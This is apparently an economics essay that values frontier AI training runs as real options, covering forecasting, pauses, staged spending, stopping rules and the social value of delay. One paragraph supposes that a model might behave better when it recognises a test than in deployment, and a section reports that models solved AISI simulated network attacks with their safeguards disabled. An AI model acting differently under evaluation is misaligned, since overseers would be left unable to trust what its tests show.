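A curve can fit the early results perfectly and still predict later ones badly. Suppose k = 2, close to a value that Khatri and colleagues fitted. At computing budgets of M/2, M and 2M, the model has made 20%, 50% and 80% of its possible gain. Those three points lie on a straight line that rises 30 percentage points with each doubling. At 4M the straight line gives 110% and the S-shaped curve gives 94%, but both fit the first three points exactly, so those points can't show which is correct. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports this problem in real runs. Both shapes fitted the observed scores well, and the one that better predicted later scores varied between runs and between benchmarks (standard tests).

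In that work, the average over five benchmarks followed a smoother path than some of the individual benchmarks. An overall measure of capability can be easier to forecast than its parts because errors in opposite directions cancel. This helps a developer that sells a general assistant, whose customers use it for many things, but it helps less with deciding whether a model can do one particular dangerous thing.

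### Revenue

These formulas leave out prices, customers and competitors, so a developer could know its next model's loss precisely and still not know whether a rival would release a better model that month. Developers also don't assume that the model with the lowest loss will be the most profitable. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that they often train a smaller model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule advises, accepting a higher loss than their training budget could achieve, because the smaller model is cheaper to run for customers.

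Even current revenue can be hard to compare between companies. News outlets reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion, but *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. OpenAI had told investors the September figure was almost $50 billion, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*.

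The gap comes from accounting. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. For certain partner sales, OpenAI counts only its own share. Mills reports that the higher figure was an attempt to calculate OpenAI's revenue Anthropic's way for investors who wanted to compare the two.

The correction shows how easily an analyst could put the wrong number into an option calculation, though it isn't a failed forecast, because it didn't reduce what customers paid OpenAI. The value of a training run depends on the profit that the new model adds, after partners' shares and the cost of serving customers. Annualised revenue covers the whole company before most costs are deducted, and is calculated by assuming that sales in a short period will continue for a year.

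### Jumps and dangerous capabilities

Some abilities are close to absent in one generation of models and reliable in the next. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in March 2026, humans could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. The adapted setup accounts for part of the rise, but even the standard score is far above the scores from eight months earlier. The March scores were so close to zero that they provided almost no basis for fitting a trend line.

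Gradual improvement in a model can produce a jump like this. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and failing any one of them ruins the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the task about 1% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task 36% of the time, and at 99% per step, 82% of the time. By measuring success on individual steps, a developer could anticipate a jump that it would miss if it measured only completed tasks.

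Breaking into a computer network has this structure, but the steps may be unknown beforehand. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no planted way in, so the testers had no fixed list of steps to measure.

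OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, a cyber range built by AISI. Its successor GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before. It had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

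Some limits of the test matter for judging the danger. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also stresses that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe public use. These limits do not make the forecast look better, because the people who built the range knew its defences and were still surprised. However, OpenAI may have had information that they lacked, and could have expected more from its models than they did.

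Progress is easier to follow once a model can do a task. GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The first success is harder to forecast, and safety rules often depend on it.

Misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, is even harder to forecast. A developer can extrapolate a tendency only if it can measure it in small models, and even then the trend may reverse. OpenAI gives the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Earlier models had done worse on it as they grew, but GPT-4 did much better. That reversal was welcome, but a tendency that looks harmless in small models could also reverse and become harmful in larger ones. A model might also behave better when it recognises a test than it does in use, so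 even an accurate forecast of its test results could miss the problem.

### What a forecast does to the value of waiting

Suppose the $5 billion run from the earlier example were certain to return $6.4 billion, the average of its good and bad cases. Running now would still be worth 6.4 − 5 = $1.40 billion, while waiting a year would be worth 1.40/1.1 = $1.27 billion. With no bad case to avoid, the developer would learn nothing useful by waiting and would only delay the profit.

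A forecast usually leaves both cases possible but helps the developer tell which one it faces. The table shows what this help is worth in billions of dollars, assuming the forecast is free and arrives today, and that waiting a year would reveal which case is true. A forecast with 80% accuracy identifies the true case 80% of the time, whether that case is good or bad.

| Accuracy of the forecast | Project value if the developer must decide now | Project value if it may wait | Value of waiting |
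|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 1.40 | 2.73 | 1.33 |
| 80% | 2.08 | 2.73 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 2.54 | 2.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |

Better forecasts make the project more valuable and waiting less valuable. But at 80% accuracy the developer should still wait, whatever the forecast. A favourable forecast raises the probability of the good case from 60% to 86%, but the expected loss from the remaining 14% chance of losing $4 billion is still greater than the cost of a year's delay. The developer should start at once only if it is at least 90% sure of the good case, which requires a forecast that is about 85% accurate.

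Small runs cost money, but they can therefore supply some of the information that waiting would. If a set of trials could reveal the true case immediately, a developer that was free to wait should pay up to $0.27 billion for them, the difference between $3.00 billion and $2.73 billion. A developer that had to decide now should pay up to $1.60 billion, because it would otherwise run without knowing the true case.

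Trial runs to predict loss take little compute. Ten runs that each used a thousandth of the main run's compute would together use 1% as much as the main run. Trial runs for reinforcement learning can take a lot. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, four times as many as their longest run, although a developer can reuse their method.

Even without uncertainty, a predictable fall in cost can be reason enough to wait, as in the zero-volatility case of the threshold formula. If the run is sure to return $6.4 billion this year or next, waiting is better when next year's cost is below $4.86 billion, a fall of less than 3%. At the rate of chip improvement used earlier, the same computing would cost $3.8 billion next year. Waiting would then be better unless the delay reduced the return by more than about 17%, which could well happen to a model that faces competition.

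Developers can also use scaling laws to estimate how much better a later model would be. At Epoch AI's rates of hardware and software progress, the same budget buys about four times as much effective compute after a year. Under a scaling law in which the reducible part of the loss falls as compute to the power −0.154, that increase would shrink the reducible part by about 19%, roughly what Chinchilla gained over Gopher. A developer that trusts scaling laws thus has a firmer reason to expect a better model if it waits, though it still has to guess whether customers will pay more for that model by then.

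### Why predictable loss does not settle the question

Developers can still learn by waiting even when they can predict loss. A scaling law may resolve technical uncertainty, such as whether a method works at scale, but waiting generally doesn't resolve that kind of uncertainty, so the scaling law doesn't remove a reason to wait. Developers may still be unsure about demand, and they can learn a lot about it in a year.

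Suppose the good case requires both that the model performs well (75% likely) and that customers want it (80% likely). Together these give the 60% chance of success in the original example, but this time waiting a year reveals only whether customers want the model.

Without a forecast of performance, running now is worth $1.40 billion and waiting is worth

0.8 × (0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 1 − 5) / 1.1 = $2.00 billion.

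Now suppose small runs reveal for certain, and at no cost, whether the model will perform well. Running at once whenever it will is worth

0.75 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 − 5) = $2.40 billion,

and waiting to learn about demand as well is worth

0.75 × 0.8 × (10 − 5) / 1.1 = $2.73 billion.

The perfect forecast of performance reduces the value of waiting from $0.60 billion to $0.33 billion, but the developer should still wait.

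A forecast can also make waiting more valuable. If the model had only a 30% chance of performing well and a 50% chance of finding customers, the developer would never run it without a forecast, even after good news about demand, so the right to wait would be worth nothing. If small runs then showed that the model would perform well, starting at once would be worth $0.50 billion, but waiting for news about demand would be worth $2.27 billion.

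The same reasoning applies to harm, to the extent that the developer would have to pay for it, so the developer may have good reason to wait even without commercial uncertainty. Suppose the run that is certain to earn $6.4 billion also has a 10% chance of producing a model with a dangerous flaw, which would cost the developer $X billion in today's money. If a year of safety research would show whether the planned model will have the flaw, and the developer would then cancel a flawed run, waiting is worth 0.9 × 1.40/1.1 = $1.15 billion. Running now is worth 1.40 − 0.1X billion dollars, so waiting is better if X is more than about 2.5. If the research would also provide a free repair, waiting is better if X is more than about 1.3.

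However, the research has to be likely to produce an answer. If the chance of a flaw would still be 10% after a year, and nobody could detect or repair it any better, the developer would gain nothing by waiting.

### Preparing safeguards instead of pausing

On a more favourable view, forecasting can make pauses unnecessary. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 report that knowing a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about safety and deployment. It planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before large training runs, and hoped other developers would do the same. If a developer knows a year ahead that its next model will be able to attack company networks, it can build and test safeguards while the model trains, so that both are ready at the same time and no pause is needed.

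In the good case of the $5 billion example, a one-year pause costs $0.45 billion. A developer that knew its model would need safeguards that took a year to build should be willing to pay up to that much extra to have them ready on time. If a forecast gave only a one-in-five chance that the model would need them, early preparation would be worth at most $0.09 billion. A profit-seeking developer may therefore not prepare on the basis of a vague forecast, even when the danger turns out to be real.

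The Zero Energy results can support either side. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra at its own "Critical" threshold for cyber capability when it launched the model in November 2026, and Constantin reports that AISI's findings support that rating. OpenAI also had cyber safeguards in place when AISI tested the model. So a developer can recognise a serious capability and have protections ready by release without a publicly known pause. But AISI tested the model only from 10 to 13 November, days before the launch and after most of the training money was spent. It also ran the tests with the safeguards off, so the results don't show whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

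Preparation works best for dangers developers can already measure in smaller models, and for safeguards they can test before the new model exists. A filter that blocks requests for help with hacking may meet both conditions, since developers can use existing models to attack it. If small models entirely lack an ability, developers may not get a reliable warning until the new model is finished. If the safeguards then take months to build, developers have to delay the release or go ahead without them.

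## Staging a training run and abandoning it partway

In the earlier examples, the developer pays for the $5 billion run all at once or not at all. Real developers spend in steps and can stop after any of them. A training effort is therefore a chain of options, in which each step buys the right to take the next. Majd and Pindyck (1985), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, call this a compound option. To value the chain, a firm works out what it would do at the last step, then what the right to reach that step is worth, and so on back to the first payment.

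Suppose the developer pays the $5 billion gradually and discovers, after spending x billion dollars, whether the model will return $10 billion or only $1 billion. In the bad case it abandons the run. Leaving aside the time the run takes, the project is worth

0.6 × (10 − (5 − x)) − x = 3 − 0.4x.

If the news comes after the developer has spent $1 billion, the project is worth $2.60 billion, compared with $1.40 billion if the developer pays everything before learning anything. If the news comes within the first $0.68 billion of spending, starting now is better than waiting a year to get the same news free. News that comes after $4 billion of spending is worthless, because finishing then costs at most $1 billion and even the bad model returns that much.

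### Learning by spending

In the standard threshold formula, a firm receives news whether or not it invests. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, study the opposite case, in which the firm learns what a project is worth only by carrying out its stages. The firm pays for each stage as it goes, collects nothing until the end, and may stop at any time. If C is the expected cost of finishing, μ the expected return and σ the standard deviation of that return, the firm should continue exactly when

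C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ].

Here Y is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the right-hand side is the average of the values of Y that are at least μ. The rule ignores discounting and assumes that uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost.

If a project will cost $5 billion to finish and nothing is uncertain, the firm needs an expected return of $5 billion to justify continuing. It needs only $3.93 billion if σ is $2.5 billion, and $1.51 billion if σ is $5 billion. Once σ is more than about 1.25 times the remaining cost, the firm should sometimes continue even when it expects the finished project to be worth less than nothing, because the next stage may bring the better news it would need to finish.

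Uncertainty therefore lowers the bar for starting here, but raises it in the threshold formula. Pindyck's 1992 paper has a small example of each effect. In the first example, the initial phase of a project costs $1, after which the project is equally likely to be complete or to need another $4. The finished project pays $2.80. The expected cost is $3, so the textbook rule rejects the project. But the firm would abandon it rather than pay the $4, so starting is worth −1 + 0.5 × 2.80 = $0.40. In the second, a project that pays $3.20 costs $3 today and is equally likely to cost $2 or $4 next period. Investing now earns $0.20, while waiting is worth 0.5 × (3.20 − 2) = $0.60.

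His general model gives a simple rule when all the uncertainty is technical and there is no discounting. A firm should start whenever the expected cost is below

V × (1 + b²/2),

where V is the value of the finished project and b measures the uncertainty about its cost. If the standard deviation of the total cost is half its expected value, b² is 0.4, and the firm should accept an expected cost of up to 1.2 times V.

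Investment data fit this distinction. *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles* (Crouzet and Eberly, 2026) reports that spending on equipment and buildings follows the business cycle closely, while spending on research and development follows it only mildly. Crouzet and Eberly show that uncertainty, which tends to rise in recessions, could cause this difference by delaying ordinary investment but encouraging experiments. Other causes could also produce the pattern.

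A frontier run involves both kinds of uncertainty. The case for spending money to learn is strongest for the cheap early steps. It doesn't justify the expensive final run unless the developer would learn something from that run in time to act on it.

Roberts and Weitzman add that a firm free to choose the order of its stages should begin with those that give the most information per dollar. An aircraft maker tests small models in a wind tunnel before it builds anything large, and an oil company runs seismic tests before it pays for a rig. AI developers do the same when they train small models first. They can't reorder everything, though, because they learn most about demand after release, when they have already paid for training. Staging therefore protects them less against a model that works but doesn't sell.

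The stopping rule also assumes that beliefs change gradually. Roberts and Weitzman leave sudden breakthroughs outside their model, and some AI capabilities have appeared suddenly.

### A pilot for the $5 billion run

Suppose the developer can pay $0.2 billion for a pilot that reveals immediately which case it faces. It then runs only in the good case, and the project is worth

0.6 × 5 − 0.2 = $2.80 billion.

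Now suppose the pilot lets the developer predict the model's loss perfectly but gives no information about what the model will earn. The pilot then leaves the chance of the good case at 60% and costs the developer $0.2 billion. The table compares the plans in billions of dollars.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Run now without a pilot | 1.40 |
| Wait a year, run only in the good case | 2.73 |
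| Pilot that reveals the payoff, run only in the good case | 2.80 |
| Pilot that reveals only the loss, run now | 1.20 |
| Pilot that reveals only the loss, wait a year | 2.53 |

The useful pilot is worth only $0.07 billion more than waiting. Waiting would be better if the pilot took more than about three months or identified the true case less than 96% of the time. That accuracy would be hard to reach because small runs predict revenue poorly. A developer that had to decide now could accept a much worse pilot. One with 90% accuracy would raise the value of its project from $1.40 billion to $2.34 billion.

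Predicting loss is valuable when the payoff depends on the loss. In the earlier case where success required both good performance and customer demand, a developer that can wait should pay up to $0.73 billion to learn about performance.

### Deploying, piloting or waiting

A pilot can also build skills that the company will use later, which is its purpose in Tewari's model of companies adopting AI. In each of two periods, a company that uses AI earns A × k × m, where A is the importance of the task, k is the company's skill at using AI, and m is the quality of the available AI models. In the first period m is 1, and nobody knows in advance what it will be in the second.

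If the company deploys now, it pays the full cost and earns money in both periods, but its system captures only a fraction, ρ, of any improvement in the available models. If it waits, it sees the improved models first and deploys only if that is profitable. If it runs a pilot, it pays a small cost and earns nothing in the first period, but it has more skill when it faces the same choice later.

In Tewari's numerical example, deployment costs 2 and adds 0.2 to an initial skill of 0.8, while a pilot costs 0.12 and adds 0.4. One unit of money in the second period is worth 0.95 units now. The table gives the value of each choice.

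| Expected later quality | ρ | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

When ρ is 0.2, raising the expected later quality from 1.8 to 2.4 adds 0.114 to the value of deploying, 0.146 to the value of waiting and 0.609 to the value of a pilot. Faster progress thus makes AI more valuable but an immediate commitment relatively less attractive, which Tewari calls the AI waiting paradox. More uncertainty about later quality, with the same average, also raises the value of pilots and waiting, but it doesn't change the value of deploying, which depends only on the average.

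These numbers are illustrations, not estimates, and they favour pilots. A pilot costs 6% as much as deployment, and the company learns twice as much from it. The company is also risk-neutral, knows beforehand exactly how much it will learn, and has no competitors in the main model. But the model ends after two periods, so a company that deploys late pays the full cost for one period of earnings, which understates the value of both pilots and waiting. Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI companies.

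Two of the model's ideas apply to AI training. A developer gains more from a trial run if its code, data and methods will also be useful for the next AI model. And a developer can commit to a large run sooner if it can add later improvements cheaply. For example, it can repeat post-training on an existing AI model when methods improve, but a better network design may require new pretraining.

The assumption that models will improve while a company waits fits companies that adopt AI, but not frontier developers, who produce those improvements themselves. If all frontier developers waited to see how good the next generation would be, the models would improve little.

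### Patches and pivots

Developers also take steps of different sizes once they have a product on the market. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a firm that can make either a cheap, easily reversed patch, such as light additional training or a price change, or a more expensive pivot that is harder to reverse, such as a switch to a new base model. The firm privately observes a randomly changing measure of its technical and reputational position. It patches when the measure falls to a lower threshold, pivots when it rises to an upper one, and waits in between.

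The firm also decides how often to publish results on performance and safety. In Buhai's model, it announces a short silence around each threshold. This leads to three predictions about what outsiders should observe:

- Published results become rarer and vary less just before a major release, and then there is a burst of them.
- Published performance settles at one level after patches and at another after pivots.
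- Debt doesn't affect when firms make easily reversible patches, and has only a limited effect on when they make pivots.

Buhai proposes checking these predictions against release notes, evaluation reports and similar documents. They are untested for now. The familiar pattern of quiet periods followed by large releases supports them only weakly, because a developer whose next model isn't ready might also go quiet.

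The model assumes that everyone can see when the firm has stopped publishing and why, so outsiders learn nothing from the silence. A real developer that stopped publishing without explanation could be concealing a bad safety result. If the first prediction is right, outsiders have the least new evidence just before the releases that are hardest to reverse, when they would most need it to judge whether a pause should start.

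### What stopping saves

A developer that abandons a run saves less than the advertised cost of the project, because it has already committed much of the money to chips, power and data centres. Epoch AI estimates how long the main steps take at different levels of investment.

| Investment in computing | Main step | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
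| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to lead times. If OpenAI's computing kept growing at its past rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. These are rough estimates, and determined builders can finish sooner. xAI completed its Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with a more typical one to two years.

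Epoch AI expects investors to expand in stages, for instance by a factor of ten at a time, and to check the returns before going further. Long lead times make staging less useful. A developer that orders a data centre two years before a run doesn't yet know how its next few models will perform or sell. If it waits for those results, it delays the run by about as long as the data centre takes to build. Anthropic has a similar problem with its cloud contracts, since it can't cancel later deliveries merely because its earlier models disappoint.

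The right to cancel a run is worth more if the developer has another use for the computing power. Suppose that $4 billion of the $5 billion pays for computing that the developer has already promised to buy, and that just before the run it learns it faces the bad case. Going ahead loses $4 billion. If the chips have no other use, cancelling also loses $4 billion, so the right to cancel is worthless. If another use would earn half of what the chips cost, cancelling loses only $2 billion. Since the bad case has a probability of 0.4, the right to cancel is then worth $0.80 billion before the developer knows which case it faces. If another use would earn back the full cost, the right is worth $1.60 billion.

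Developers can move computing between uses fairly easily. Epoch AI expected the computing used for training to keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, even if developers acquired new capacity more slowly, because they would give training a larger share of what they had. A developer could also move chips from a cancelled run to experiments, serving customers or safety research. The chips would be as useful as before if the developer cancelled because of a flaw in one model, but their other commercial uses would also have lost value if it cancelled because demand for AI had collapsed.

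### Projects that take years to build

Majd and Pindyck study how a long construction period affects these decisions. In their main example, a firm builds a factory for $6 million and can spend at most $1 million a year. The interest rate is 2%, the cost of delay is 6% and the volatility is 20%. Halting and resuming cost nothing, and the unfinished factory has no resale value. The table shows how much a completed factory would have to be worth today for the firm to spend the next instalment.

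| Still to spend ($ million) | Value needed to go on ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 11.02 |
| 5 | 9.49 |
| 4 | 7.03 |
| 3 | 5.21 |
| 2 | 3.32 |
| 1 | 1.82 |

The firm should start building only if a completed factory would be worth at least $11.02 million, about twice the $5.65 million present value of its spending. If it could build the factory instantly, the threshold would be $8.6 million. The required value falls quickly once construction begins. If completed factories are worth only $6 million when the firm has spent half the money, it should finish the factory, even though it would not start a new one at that value. Companies that continue with disappointing projects are therefore not necessarily being stubborn, because they have less left to spend than when they started.

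Long construction also changes how the cost of delay, δ, affects the threshold for starting. In the standard formula, a higher δ always lowers the threshold. In this example, the threshold falls from $20.09 million to $11.02 million as δ rises from 2% to 6%, but then increases to $12.81 million when δ reaches 12%. A high δ makes waiting expensive, but it also reduces what the project will be worth by the time it is finished. A developer that loses customers quickly to better models faces both effects when it orders a data centre years ahead.

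Majd and Pindyck find that uncertainty makes firms more reluctant to start. Bar-Ilan and Strange (1996) find that it can make firms invest sooner when projects have long construction lags. A firm that waits for strong demand before it starts building may miss the best years during construction. If it starts early, it is ready for strong demand, and if it can still abandon the project, it limits its losses when demand is weak. *Time-to-build and the inverse U-shape investment-uncertainty relationship* solves a modified version of Bar-Ilan and Strange's model and finds that uncertainty discourages investment when the lag is short. When the lag is long enough, a moderate increase in uncertainty encourages investment and a large one discourages it. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* finds that with a long enough lag and no discounting, the firm should follow the plan it would have made without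 uncertainty.

The lag is years for a data centre but usually months for a training run. Uncertainty about demand may therefore be a reason both to order computing early and to delay deciding what to train on it. A developer that does both can still choose which models to train, but it has already paid for the chips, so it is under pressure to use them for something.

Stopping also becomes more expensive as a run proceeds. In the good case of the $5 billion example, a year's pause costs the developer $0.45 billion before any spending and $0.86 billion when only $0.5 billion of spending remains. Giving up the run for good would cost $5 billion at the start and $9.5 billion at that late stage. These figures assume that the chips stand idle, and using them for other work would reduce the costs. A developer therefore has the most to lose by obeying a safety condition that it can test only near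 the end of a run.

### Stopping rules fixed in advance

All of these calculations assume that a developer will stop when stopping is worth more than continuing. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, doubt that firms do this with open-ended projects. They argue that paying in instalments gives a firm flexibility only if it will abandon the project after bad results, which firms find hard unless they have decided beforehand what would count as failure.

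Financial options don't have this problem, because the holder of a share option can't change the share's value, sees its price every day and has to decide by a fixed date. A research team can work to improve its project, has no market price to consult and often has no deadline. Failure is also impossible to prove, since missing a target shows only that the team didn't reach it with the time and money it had. The team can always suggest another method or another group of customers. Managers who run a project usually want it to continue, so they tend to disagree with the executives who compare it with other projects.

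This difficulty is especially serious for AI developers. If a model disappoints after pretraining, its developer can try more reinforcement learning, better data, a cheaper version or a specialised market. Deciding whether to abandon the model is hard because some of these attempts may well succeed. Scaling laws help only a little, by letting the developer stop a run whose loss is much worse than predicted.

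Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to fix the project's scope, deadline and criteria for success at the start. They accept that a team that stops on schedule may throw away a discovery nobody had in mind when the project began.

In *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow reply that abandonment is only one kind of flexibility, and that a firm can also change a project's size or direction. They object to rigid criteria because a firm sets them when it knows least, and what it learns later may show that the criteria were wrong. They also see fixed criteria as just one of several practices that help organisations end projects.

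Another reply, *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004), argues that firms are unlikely to keep funding failing projects in this way unless they are regulated or nonprofit, and that firms need freedom over timing when returns are volatile. Pindyck cites theoretical work by MacKie-Mason (1991) showing that firms may instead abandon too many projects when managers learn more about a project's costs than the investors funding it.

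Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *Real options and real tradeoffs*, answer that their critics treat stopping as a mere problem of implementation. They distinguish a project that opens a known set of later investments from an experiment that keeps suggesting new ones, and argue that a firm can't stop experiments efficiently without losing some discoveries. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, adds that escalation can be rational when costs are sunk, which is consistent with the falling thresholds in the factory example.

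The replies show that a project can have option value without a fixed stopping rule. An analyst who assigns value to a developer's right to abandon a run should still ask what result would make the developer stop, who would decide, and when. If nobody can answer these questions, the run in the $5 billion example should be valued closer to $1.40 billion than to $2.60 billion.

The dispute also matters for conditional pauses, since a trigger is a stopping rule that a developer fixes in advance. McGrath and her colleagues have a good argument for revising triggers, because early safety tests can turn out to measure the wrong thing. But a developer with a nearly finished and profitable model has a strong financial reason to find fault with the test that would stop it. Allowing changes to triggers only between runs could reduce that temptation while keeping some of the benefit of learning.

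## When waiting protects society from irreversible harm

A developer counts only its own profits and losses, so society may have a strong reason to wait even when the developer has none, especially if the harm would be irreversible.

### Quasi-option value

Economists first worked out this reason for waiting while studying wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that a planner may develop now or later. The development is irreversible, and nobody yet knows how much people will come to value the land in its natural state. Preserving the land lets the planner decide after learning more, which gives preservation an extra value that Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. A planner who compares only the expected benefits of the two uses ignores this value and will sometimes develop too soon. Claude Henry published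 a similar result in the same year.

The value to society of waiting, like the value of a firm's option to wait, doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. A pause could therefore have irreversible costs if it destroyed something that society couldn't rebuild.

Expecting better information tomorrow can justify either a smaller, more cautious commitment today or a larger one, as Larry Epstein showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980). The direction depends on how the benefit of committing slightly more varies with what the planner later believes. Better information is a reason to commit less today if a graph of that benefit against the belief is concave (bends downwards), and more if it is convex. If the graph is neither, there is no general rule.

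For instance, suppose society can spend $1 billion now on a data centre that it can't resell. Next year the data centre could run an AI system that is equally likely to bring $10 billion in benefits or do $20 billion in harm. If nobody will know which by then, society shouldn't run the system, so it shouldn't build the data centre either. If society will know in time, the data centre is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = $4 billion, ignoring interest. The prospect of learning then justifies an irreversible investment, because building now keeps open the choice to run the system later.

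### A run that could harm outsiders

Suppose the $5 billion run is certain to return $6.4 billion, so the developer gains $1.40 billion. It also has a 5% chance of producing a model that does $50 billion of harm to other people, none of which the developer pays for. A year of research would reveal whether the model will be harmful, and society could then cancel the run. Running now is worth

1.40 − 0.05 × 50 = −$1.10 billion

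to society, and waiting is worth

0.95 × 1.40 / 1.1 = $1.21 billion.

For society, never training the model is better than training it now, but waiting is better than either. Waiting costs the developer $0.19 billion but leaves society $2.31 billion better off than starting the run at once. Because the possible harm is much larger than the profit, waiting is better than training now whenever the chance of harm is above about 0.26%.

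The example so far leaves out benefits to outsiders, such as new medicines or cheaper services. The table adds them, on the assumption that they arrive whether or not the model is harmful. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| Outside benefits | Run now | Wait a year | Quasi-option value | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.10 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 8.90 | 9.85 | 1.75 | 0.95 |
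| 20 | 18.90 | 18.48 | 1.30 | 0 |

Running now is better if outside benefits exceed about $17 billion. That threshold rises to about $27 billion if a harmful model would bring no outside benefits.

*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains why the last two columns differ. Quasi-option value is the value of the information to a society that has already decided to wait. Investment theorists define the value of waiting as quasi-option value minus the cost of the delay. With $20 billion in outside benefits, the research would be worth $1.30 billion to a society that waited, but the delay would cost $1.72 billion. Showing that a pause would produce valuable information is therefore not enough to justify it.

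The year of research may also yield no useful information, with probability q. If society then leaves the model untrained, waiting is worth (1 − q) × $1.21 billion when there are no outside benefits, or $0.60 billion at q = 0.5. If the developer would go ahead anyway after failed research, waiting has a negative value once q is above about 55%. With $10 billion in outside benefits, society should start training at once if q is above about 54%.

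### Learning by waiting

In the example, society learns everything at the end of one year. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies a world in which it learns gradually. Each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which is what the model counts as a disaster. If that happens, some industries that have switched can't switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident it becomes that none is coming.

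When both technologies suit every industry equally well, an industry should switch if

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(r − g_O) + (h − 1) × Q_N/(r − g_N)].

Q_N and Q_O are the yearly output of the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and r is the discount rate. The left side is the yearly gain from switching. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster lies ahead, λ is the rate at which it arrives if so, and η is the chance that the industry gets stuck with the new technology. The bracket is the present value of what a stuck industry loses, including the old technology's output and the net damage. The damage as a multiple of the new technology's output is h. Industries with a low h should switch first, and others should follow as μ falls.

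Surprisingly, the formula implies that adoption should almost stop as g_N rises towards r, because the bracket grows without limit. A faster-growing technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and most of its benefits lie so far in the future that a short delay hardly reduces them.

In their numerical example, society initially sees a 20% chance that a disaster lies ahead. If one does, it would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the industries that had switched to the new technology would then be unable to switch back, with damages of one to five times output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, and almost 60 years if the new one grows at 3.8%.

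These delays are long partly because both technologies begin at the same quality, so at first an industry gains nothing by switching. Under the formula, no industry should switch for about the first 18 years in the slower case and 9 in the faster one. A technology that was already much better than the old one would justify earlier adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman also warn that nobody knows the right values for the model's parameters, and that faster adoption can be optimal if regulators can prevent misuse.

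Private firms adopt the technology too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on each industry could correct this, but the government would need to know the damages in each one. A simpler rule is to ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until society is more confident that it is safe.

### Learning by using the technology

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that news about harm arrives at the same rate no matter how many industries use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harm is discovered only through use. In his model of learning by doing, a planner who adopts AI at 40% of the maximum rate has a 40% chance of discovering any harm before the second of two periods.

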